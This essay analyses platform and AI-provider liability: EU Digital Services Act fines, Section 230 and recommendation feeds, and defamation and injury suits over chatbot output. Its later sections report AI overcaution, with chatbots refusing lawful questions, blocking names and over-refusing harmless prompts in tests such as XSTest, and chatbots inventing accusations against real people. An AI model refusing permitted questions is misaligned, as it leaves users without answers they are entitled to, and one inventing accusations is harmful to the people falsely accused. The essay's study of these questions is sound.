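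The duty also remains vague, because a platform must protect both civic discourse and free expression, and the Act gives it no rule for choosing between them. The better reading of the Act is a narrow one. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on free expression only where the law provides for them, so the Commission may demand better systems but may not use Article 35 to ban a category of lawful opinion. This reading rebuts the claim that the Act makes the Commission a judge of truth, but it gives less protection against a company that guesses what the Commission wants and removes more than the Commission could lawfully demand. Even a duty that suits intermediaries can be badly calibrated, and whether this one is depends largely on which failures the Commission actually punishes.

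### What the Commission has punished

For a long time, the European Commission issued no fines under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, written before the first fine, attributed the delay partly to the law's complexity and partly to trade tensions with the United States. By early November 2026, the Commission had listed three fines totalling 870 million euros, none of them for leaving lawful speech online.

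The Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025 for transparency failures, namely its misleading blue ticks, its inadequate advertising archive and the obstacles it put in the way of researchers. The 200 million euro fine on the online marketplace Temu in May 2026 concerned risk assessment instead. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) reports that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping and had not examined whether its own recommendations promoted illegal products. AliExpress, another marketplace, received the largest fine, 550 million euros, in July. *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had failed to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods.

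The record so far contradicts the claim that the Commission uses fines to make platforms delete lawful opinions. But two of the three cases were about merchandise, so they reveal little about how the Commission would treat a dispute over political speech. The Commission has been investigating X's handling of illegal content and information manipulation since December 2023, and TikTok's handling of election risks since December 2024. Neither investigation had produced a final decision on those points by November 2026, so platforms still have no ruling on what counts as a negative effect on civic discourse.

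Several of the Commission's preliminary findings bear more directly on speech. Sarah K, writing for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for strict enforcement, notes that the Commission has objected to infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. These features affect how long people watch regardless of what the videos contain, so changing them poses little danger to any particular viewpoint.

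The case against TikTok's "For You" feed is harder to classify. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that the Commission preliminarily found in November 2026 that the feed draws users into long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials called it their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. Most of these videos are presumably lawful, and a single one may be harmless or even comforting. The Commission objects to the endless repetition. TikTok could respond by mixing in other subjects, so that each creator would lose some viewers but none would be silenced. It could also demote everything that mentions depression, including advice from people who have recovered. Broad demotion may be simpler to build and to demonstrate to an auditor.

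The Commission has also acted on behalf of users whose posts are removed. In October 2025 it preliminarily found fault with Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and for appealing against moderation, and in November 2026 it made Meta's promises to improve them binding. *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that users who appeal will get a text box for their arguments and can attach up to three files, and that reporting a post will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Easier reporting will help victims, but it also makes false complaints easier to file, so the net effect on lawful posts is uncertain. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) points out that the commitments do not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions.

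### What the removal data can show

Platforms must send their statements of reasons to a public database, which has given researchers an unusually large record of moderation. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million entries that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. The platforms differed greatly in what they restricted and how. A substantial share of the data was inconsistent, and X's data was the most inconsistent. Platforms attribute nearly all their decisions to their own terms and very few to illegality.

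According to the Commission, platforms reverse roughly 30% of appealed decisions. This shows that appeals often succeed, but it does not measure the rate of over-removal. If users appeal against 10 of every 100 removals and win three times, the platform has admitted three mistakes. There may be others among the 90 uncontested removals and the seven rejected appeals. A reversal also means only that the post complied with the platform's terms. If a lawful post breaks those terms, it stays down and the platform counts the removal as correct.

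The data also cannot show whether the Act caused a removal. Platforms mostly enforce rules they chose themselves, as defenders of the Act can point out, but a company that feared a fine might widen its terms. The database would then record every later removal under the new wording as the company's own choice. As with Germany's NetzDG, a researcher would need to compare removals with and without the law. But the database has no entries from before the Act's duties began, and a comparison with other countries is unreliable if platforms change their rules everywhere at once.

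### When a recommendation is the platform's own speech

American courts have instead addressed recommendation systems through ordinary injury suits. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after TikTok's "For You" feed showed her ten-year-old daughter, Nylah, a video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Nylah tried it and died. A trial court dismissed the case under Section 230 because another user had made the video.

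The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit revived the suit. Weeks earlier, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court had said that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a feed is TikTok's own speech under the First Amendment, it is not information that someone else supplied, so Section 230 does not protect it. The court suggested that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

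It is doubtful that a platform loses Section 230 protection for curating content because the First Amendment treats that curation as the platform's own expression. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court expressly left aside feeds that respond solely to what users do. A newspaper also expresses its own judgment when it chooses which readers' letters to print, even though other people wrote them. Section 230 bars courts from treating online services as publishers of other people's content, and choosing what to carry is much of what publishers do.

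In most cases, liability for recommendations would also encourage platforms to suppress content that looks risky. TikTok recommends vast numbers of videos and gains almost nothing from any one of them, so if it were liable for each, it would stop recommending those that looked risky. This would be close to removal for videos that depend on the feed for their audience. The argument for liability is stronger when a plaintiff objects to something that only the platform does, such as recommending dangerous stunts to an account it knows belongs to a child. The people who post the videos don't make that decision, and a court could require the platform to take care in making it without holding the platform liable for every video.

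Other courts have been reluctant to follow *Anderson*. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her main claims, because arranging and sorting content is part of publishing it. A New York appeals court also ruled for the platforms, by three to two, in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), which arose from a racist mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protected the platforms if the feed was other people's speech, and the First Amendment protected them if it was their own. But treating the feed as the platforms' own protected speech would not by itself rule out liability, since newspapers can be liable for libel even though their articles are also protected speech.

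## Liability and duties for what generative AI says

Someone libelled on a message board might sue the person who wrote the post, the company that hosted it, or both. A chatbot's answer has no separate human author. The user wrote only the question, a model generated the answer, and nobody at the provider, the company that runs the chatbot, saw either. If the answer falsely calls a man a fraud, the provider is usually the only party he can sue. Whether fear of such suits produces collateral censorship depends partly on whose speech the provider would be suppressing.

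### Whose speech an answer is

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) argue that the First Amendment should protect most AI output. They consider three parties whose rights might be at stake, including the provider and the user as a speaker. The provider chooses the training data and uses human feedback to encourage some answers over others, much as a newspaper hires reporters and sets procedures for them. They concede that this argument may cover too much, since many ordinary business decisions affect what a company says. Users draft and edit their own writing with chatbots, and courts have protected the filming of police officers in public because the footage helps the person filming to speak later.

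They argue mainly from the user's rights as a listener. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign government propaganda by post, and readers have a protected interest in reading Aristotle even though the dead have no constitutional rights. By the same reasoning, a state could not forbid chatbots from criticising the government.

Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, replies that when a model produces text, nobody with constitutional rights is communicating. Developers build a system that can express almost any idea, including ideas they would reject, so its answers are no more their speech than a child's remarks are her parents'. The answers are not the user's speech either, because she asked in order to get something she had not thought of. Salib would still give them some protection, at a lower level, because people listen to them and use them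 as a tool for their own speech. The lower level matters to him because laws against dangerous outputs, such as instructions for making a new virus, have to restrict what models output, and even the best of those laws might fail the strictest constitutional tests.

Both sides accept that users have an interest in hearing the answers, so they are closer than their titles suggest. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) disputes even this, arguing that an audience doesn't turn output into speech any more than a person who hears a tree fall turns the crash into speech. The analogy is weak because the sound of a falling tree isn't designed to communicate, while companies train models to produce text that people will understand, and keep adjusting their output.

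Whether a chatbot's refusal counts as "collateral censorship" depends on whose speech the answer would have been, because the term refers to suppressing another person's speech. If the answer is the provider's own speech, a refusal is self-censorship, and if it is nobody's speech, the refusal silences no speaker. In either case, an objection to the refusal has to rest on the user who gets no answer and on the writers whose work the model would have passed on. For example, if a chatbot refuses to discuss a firm whose employee has published an article with evidence of falsified accounts, the article stays online but fewer people learn of it.

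Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, argues that AI output probably has broad protection but remains subject to defamation law.

### Why Section 230 probably does not apply

Section 230 protects against liability for information that someone else supplied, and it treats anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing information as a supplier of it. If a model falsely states that someone was convicted of a crime, the model has created that allegation. In *Can AI Libel You* (Hoover Institution, 2026), law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why the statute does not protect AI-generated content.

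A provider would have a better claim to immunity where the chatbot quotes a website word for word, because another person wrote those words. Summaries are a harder case. If one article reports complaints about a firm and another reports the conviction of a firm with a similar name, a summary that confuses the two firms contains an accusation that neither author made.

Companies have barely tested whether Section 230 covers what their chatbots say. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (October 2025) reported that the law had not yet come up in the suits over chatbots and teenagers. Google also did not raise it when it asked a court to dismiss a defamation case in 2026. Lawyers can have tactical reasons for omitting an argument, but these defendants had a great deal to gain from immunity.

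### Author or intermediary

Wu's test is based on incentives, and its result for AI providers is mixed. A provider resembles an original speaker because its system composes the text, users take the text to be the chatbot's own answer, and a victim has no other author to pursue.

But the provider has an intermediary's incentives. It has no cause to advance through any one answer, and its reputation doesn't depend on any one answer. It hasn't seen the firm's ledgers, and its staff cannot check millions of answers a day. Refusing to answer does it little harm, while a false accusation might bring a lawsuit.

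Refusing a request still costs a chatbot provider more than deleting a post costs a host, because many chatbot users pay and can leave. In the earlier example, a host that earned a cent from a post would accept at most a one in 200,000 risk of paying damages of 2,000. Suppose a chatbot subscriber is worth 240 a year, and each needless refusal raises the chance that she cancels by one in a thousand. Each such refusal then costs the provider 0.24, so it would accept a risk of up to about one in 8,300 to avoid refusing. That is 24 times the host's limit, but still far below the author's one in 40. Customers also notice a refusal more easily than a deleted post, though they may not notice when an answer leaves something out without saying so.

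Customers will put the least pressure on AI companies to answer questions that few people ask. A company would lose subscribers if its chatbot refused to discuss cancer, but hardly any if it refused to discuss a particular local businessman.

Unlike a host, a provider can make the model search before answering, cite a source or flag uncertainty, so liability may lead to a more careful answer instead of a refusal. How often it does depends on whether these measures work reliably enough to satisfy a court.

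### False statements about real people

The first major American ruling favoured the provider. ChatGPT had falsely told a user that Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, had been accused of embezzlement. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that a Georgia court dismissed his claim in May 2025 because ChatGPT carried warnings about inaccurate answers and the user admitted he had not believed this one. According to Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, the court also found no negligence, given the company's efforts to reduce errors and warn users about those that remained. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the court refused to make a company liable for every false statement its model produces, but criticises the court for referring to industry standards, which are expensive to litigate.

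Under *Walters*, a provider can protect itself with warnings and general efforts at accuracy, without having to refuse lawful questions. But a warning does little for the person defamed if readers ignore it.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further with his suit against Google. He complains of 22 statements by its AI tools in 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a claim that he had shot a man. In July 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the suit, applying Delaware's lenient rule that a claim can proceed if success is merely possible (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She let Starbuck rely for now on the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 people. Because the rule is so lenient and that number may well be another invention, the decision is weak evidence of who should win.

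The ruling on notice matters more for incentives. Starbuck is treated as a public figure for this motion, so under *New York Times v. Sullivan* he must ultimately prove that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. His representatives had written to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 statements. Adams held that the letters could help show this knowledge, although the court had not seen what they said, and she left the effect of Google's disclaimers for later. She distinguished *Walters* partly because that plaintiff had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false.

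If other courts agree, a complaint to an AI provider will have some of the same effect as a complaint to a web host under a notice rule. The provider will know that its model has generated false statements about a named person and will have trouble guaranteeing that it won't generate more. Blocking the name would be an easy fix, but it would also block true statements, including ones the complainant would like to hide.

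In May 2026, a Munich court went further and treated Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, as Google's own content (LG München I, 2026). It denied Google the protections that European law gives to hosts and search engines. The summaries had linked a publishing house and its subsidiary to scams and "subscription traps" after apparently confusing them with other companies. Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites, and so was liable only if someone told it of an obvious violation. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) reports that the court relied on the summaries' independent wording, their advice to readers and their inclusion of claims found in none of the sources. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) adds that the court worried that victims would otherwise have no remedy.

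The court issued an interim injunction, with a penalty of up to 250,000 euros for each violation. It held that removing the summary was not enough, because the system could produce a similar one at any time. Google said it would appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026).

Google could easily comply by showing no summary when someone searches for a company's name together with "scam". Users would then lose summaries that accurately warn of real scams, although they could still find such warnings through the ordinary search results. A better solution was already in use before the judgment, when newer summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. This correction followed a formal complaint, so legal pressure may have led to a more accurate answer in at least this case.

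Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case about summaries that recommended cheap imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz explains that these summaries stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a source, and that users would not take them for Google's own advertising. Although the cases involve different areas of law, together they give providers a reason to keep answers close to identifiable sources, which could make the answers duller without reducing their number.

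### Injuries to users and others

Besides defamation suits, AI companies face suits alleging that their chatbots harmed users. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which she said had helped build the technology.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She allowed Character.AI to assert its users' right to receive speech but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that its chatbots' output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about design defects, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

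The judge left open whether the output is protected, though Tech Justice Law Project, which supports the plaintiffs' side, presents the ruling as a finding that it is not. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech* (2025) argues that she should have recognised it as speech. The case never resolved the question. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several such suits. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that the court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case.

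The distinction between design and ideas resembles Wu's exception for duties that make sense only for an intermediary. An age check, as in the MySpace case, fits that exception well. Garcia's complaint that the characters were too human is harder to fit, because making them less human would change what they say to everyone, including adults who know they are talking to a machine.

Volokh, quoted by Bloomberg Government, compares these suits to blaming Shakespeare for romanticizing teenage suicide in *Romeo and Juliet*. He does not want juries deciding whether a work was unreasonable because of how a tiny fraction of its audience reacted. But a chatbot, unlike a play, can respond to the same person every night for months, and its provider can build it to detect when that person mentions suicide and respond differently. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to features that exploit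 the same capacity, including a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

The best argument for liability is that the provider designs the product, profits from it, and can test changes across millions of conversations, while a parent may not know the conversations exist. Without liability, the company earns revenue from features that keep a lonely teenager talking, and the family bears the harm. If companies must pay for some of that harm, they have a financial reason to prevent it, and those that already spend money on prevention are less likely to lose customers to careless rivals with lower costs. Treating the output as speech would not necessarily rule out liability. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor also quoted by Bloomberg Government, points out that threats and incitement are speech too, and the First Amendment does not protect them.

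The suit against OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University extends the argument to people who were not using the chatbot. They accepted no terms of service and saw no warnings, so their claim to compensation may seem stronger than a user's. Over-refusal is also a greater danger, because almost all questions about guns are lawful and harmless. If one such question in a million came from a future attacker, refusing them all would turn away 999,999 other people. A duty to respond to a clear statement of violent intent would affect far fewer people.

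### Duties set by statute

Legislators can specify what a provider must do instead of leaving juries to decide after an injury. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are designed for humanlike social interaction. Among other duties, an operator must disclose that its chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. This disclosure duty gives the operator almost no reason to refuse anything. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, which changes the design of the product but not what it can discuss.

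The duties about content carry more risk. The operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicidal content, including a referral to crisis services when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. It must also take reasonable measures against certain sexual material for known minors. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. An operator might respond by ending every conversation that mentions suicide, including one with a bereaved sister or a student writing about *Hamlet*. The law does not require this, and a referral followed by a careful answer would be a better protocol. But an operator concerned only with avoiding liability may prefer to end the conversation.

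The proposed AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers. Because it covers the product as a whole instead of a list of outputs, it could address harms that nobody foresaw, but developers would find it harder to know when they had done enough. The pressure to refuse questions would depend largely on how courts define a defect. If a plaintiff must show that a safer design was available at reasonable cost, a developer whose chatbot sometimes gives bad answers can argue that the alternatives would have made it much less useful. If a jury can infer a defect from one terrible answer, the Act would encourage refusals on any subject that might produce one. SB 243's disclosure duty poses the least danger to lawful answers, its content duties pose a moderate danger on a few subjects, and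 a broad version of product liability could pose a greater danger on many.

### What companies have suppressed

A clear sign of collateral censorship by an AI provider came in late 2024, when users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT described him as a criminal in a bribery scandal. He had in fact been the whistleblower. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. The block stopped the false statements, but it also kept ChatGPT from naming Hood when describing what he had exposed, and from naming other people who shared the blocked names.

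Even here the cause is not certain. OpenAI said a similar block on the name David Mayer was a mistake and removed it. Some of the people on the list may have made privacy requests, which raise different legal issues. Still, blocking a person's name after they threaten a defamation suit is close to what the theory predicts.

Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio in November 2025 is more ambiguous. Gemma is a family of models that developers can download and adapt, and AI Studio is Google's website for trying out models. Google removed Gemma from the site after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented a rape allegation against her, which she called defamation. Developers could still use Gemma by other means. Google said that people had been asking Gemma factual questions on the site, which it was not meant for. Starbuck had sued days earlier, so fear of liability is a plausible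 motive. But Blackburn also had influence over how Congress regulates Google, and the company might have given in to her without any legal risk, as in the cases of informal pressure described earlier.

Many refusals have no obvious connection with liability. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes asking ChatGPT and Gemini for examples of how the comedian Lenny Bruce tested the limits of free speech. Both praised him but would not quote the material. A lawsuit over a quotation seems unlikely, since Bruce died in 1966 and New York State pardoned him in 2003 for his obscenity conviction. ChatGPT's stated reason was that it should be respectful to all users, which suggests company policy.

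Researchers measure over-refusal by giving models harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. In a 2023 test called XSTest, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of such questions outright. Safety training is a likelier explanation than fear of liability, because no court had yet ruled on a chatbot defamation claim and most of the questions carried no realistic legal risk. The figure is too old to describe current models, and even a newer refusal rate would not show why a company trained its model to refuse.

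None of this evidence separates the effect of liability from the effects of company policy, safety training or political pressure. The Munich ruling could help researchers do so, unless Google changed its system everywhere at once. They could compare how often Google shows summaries for searches about alleged scams in Germany and in Austria, before and after May 2026, and check whether the remaining summaries became more accurate.
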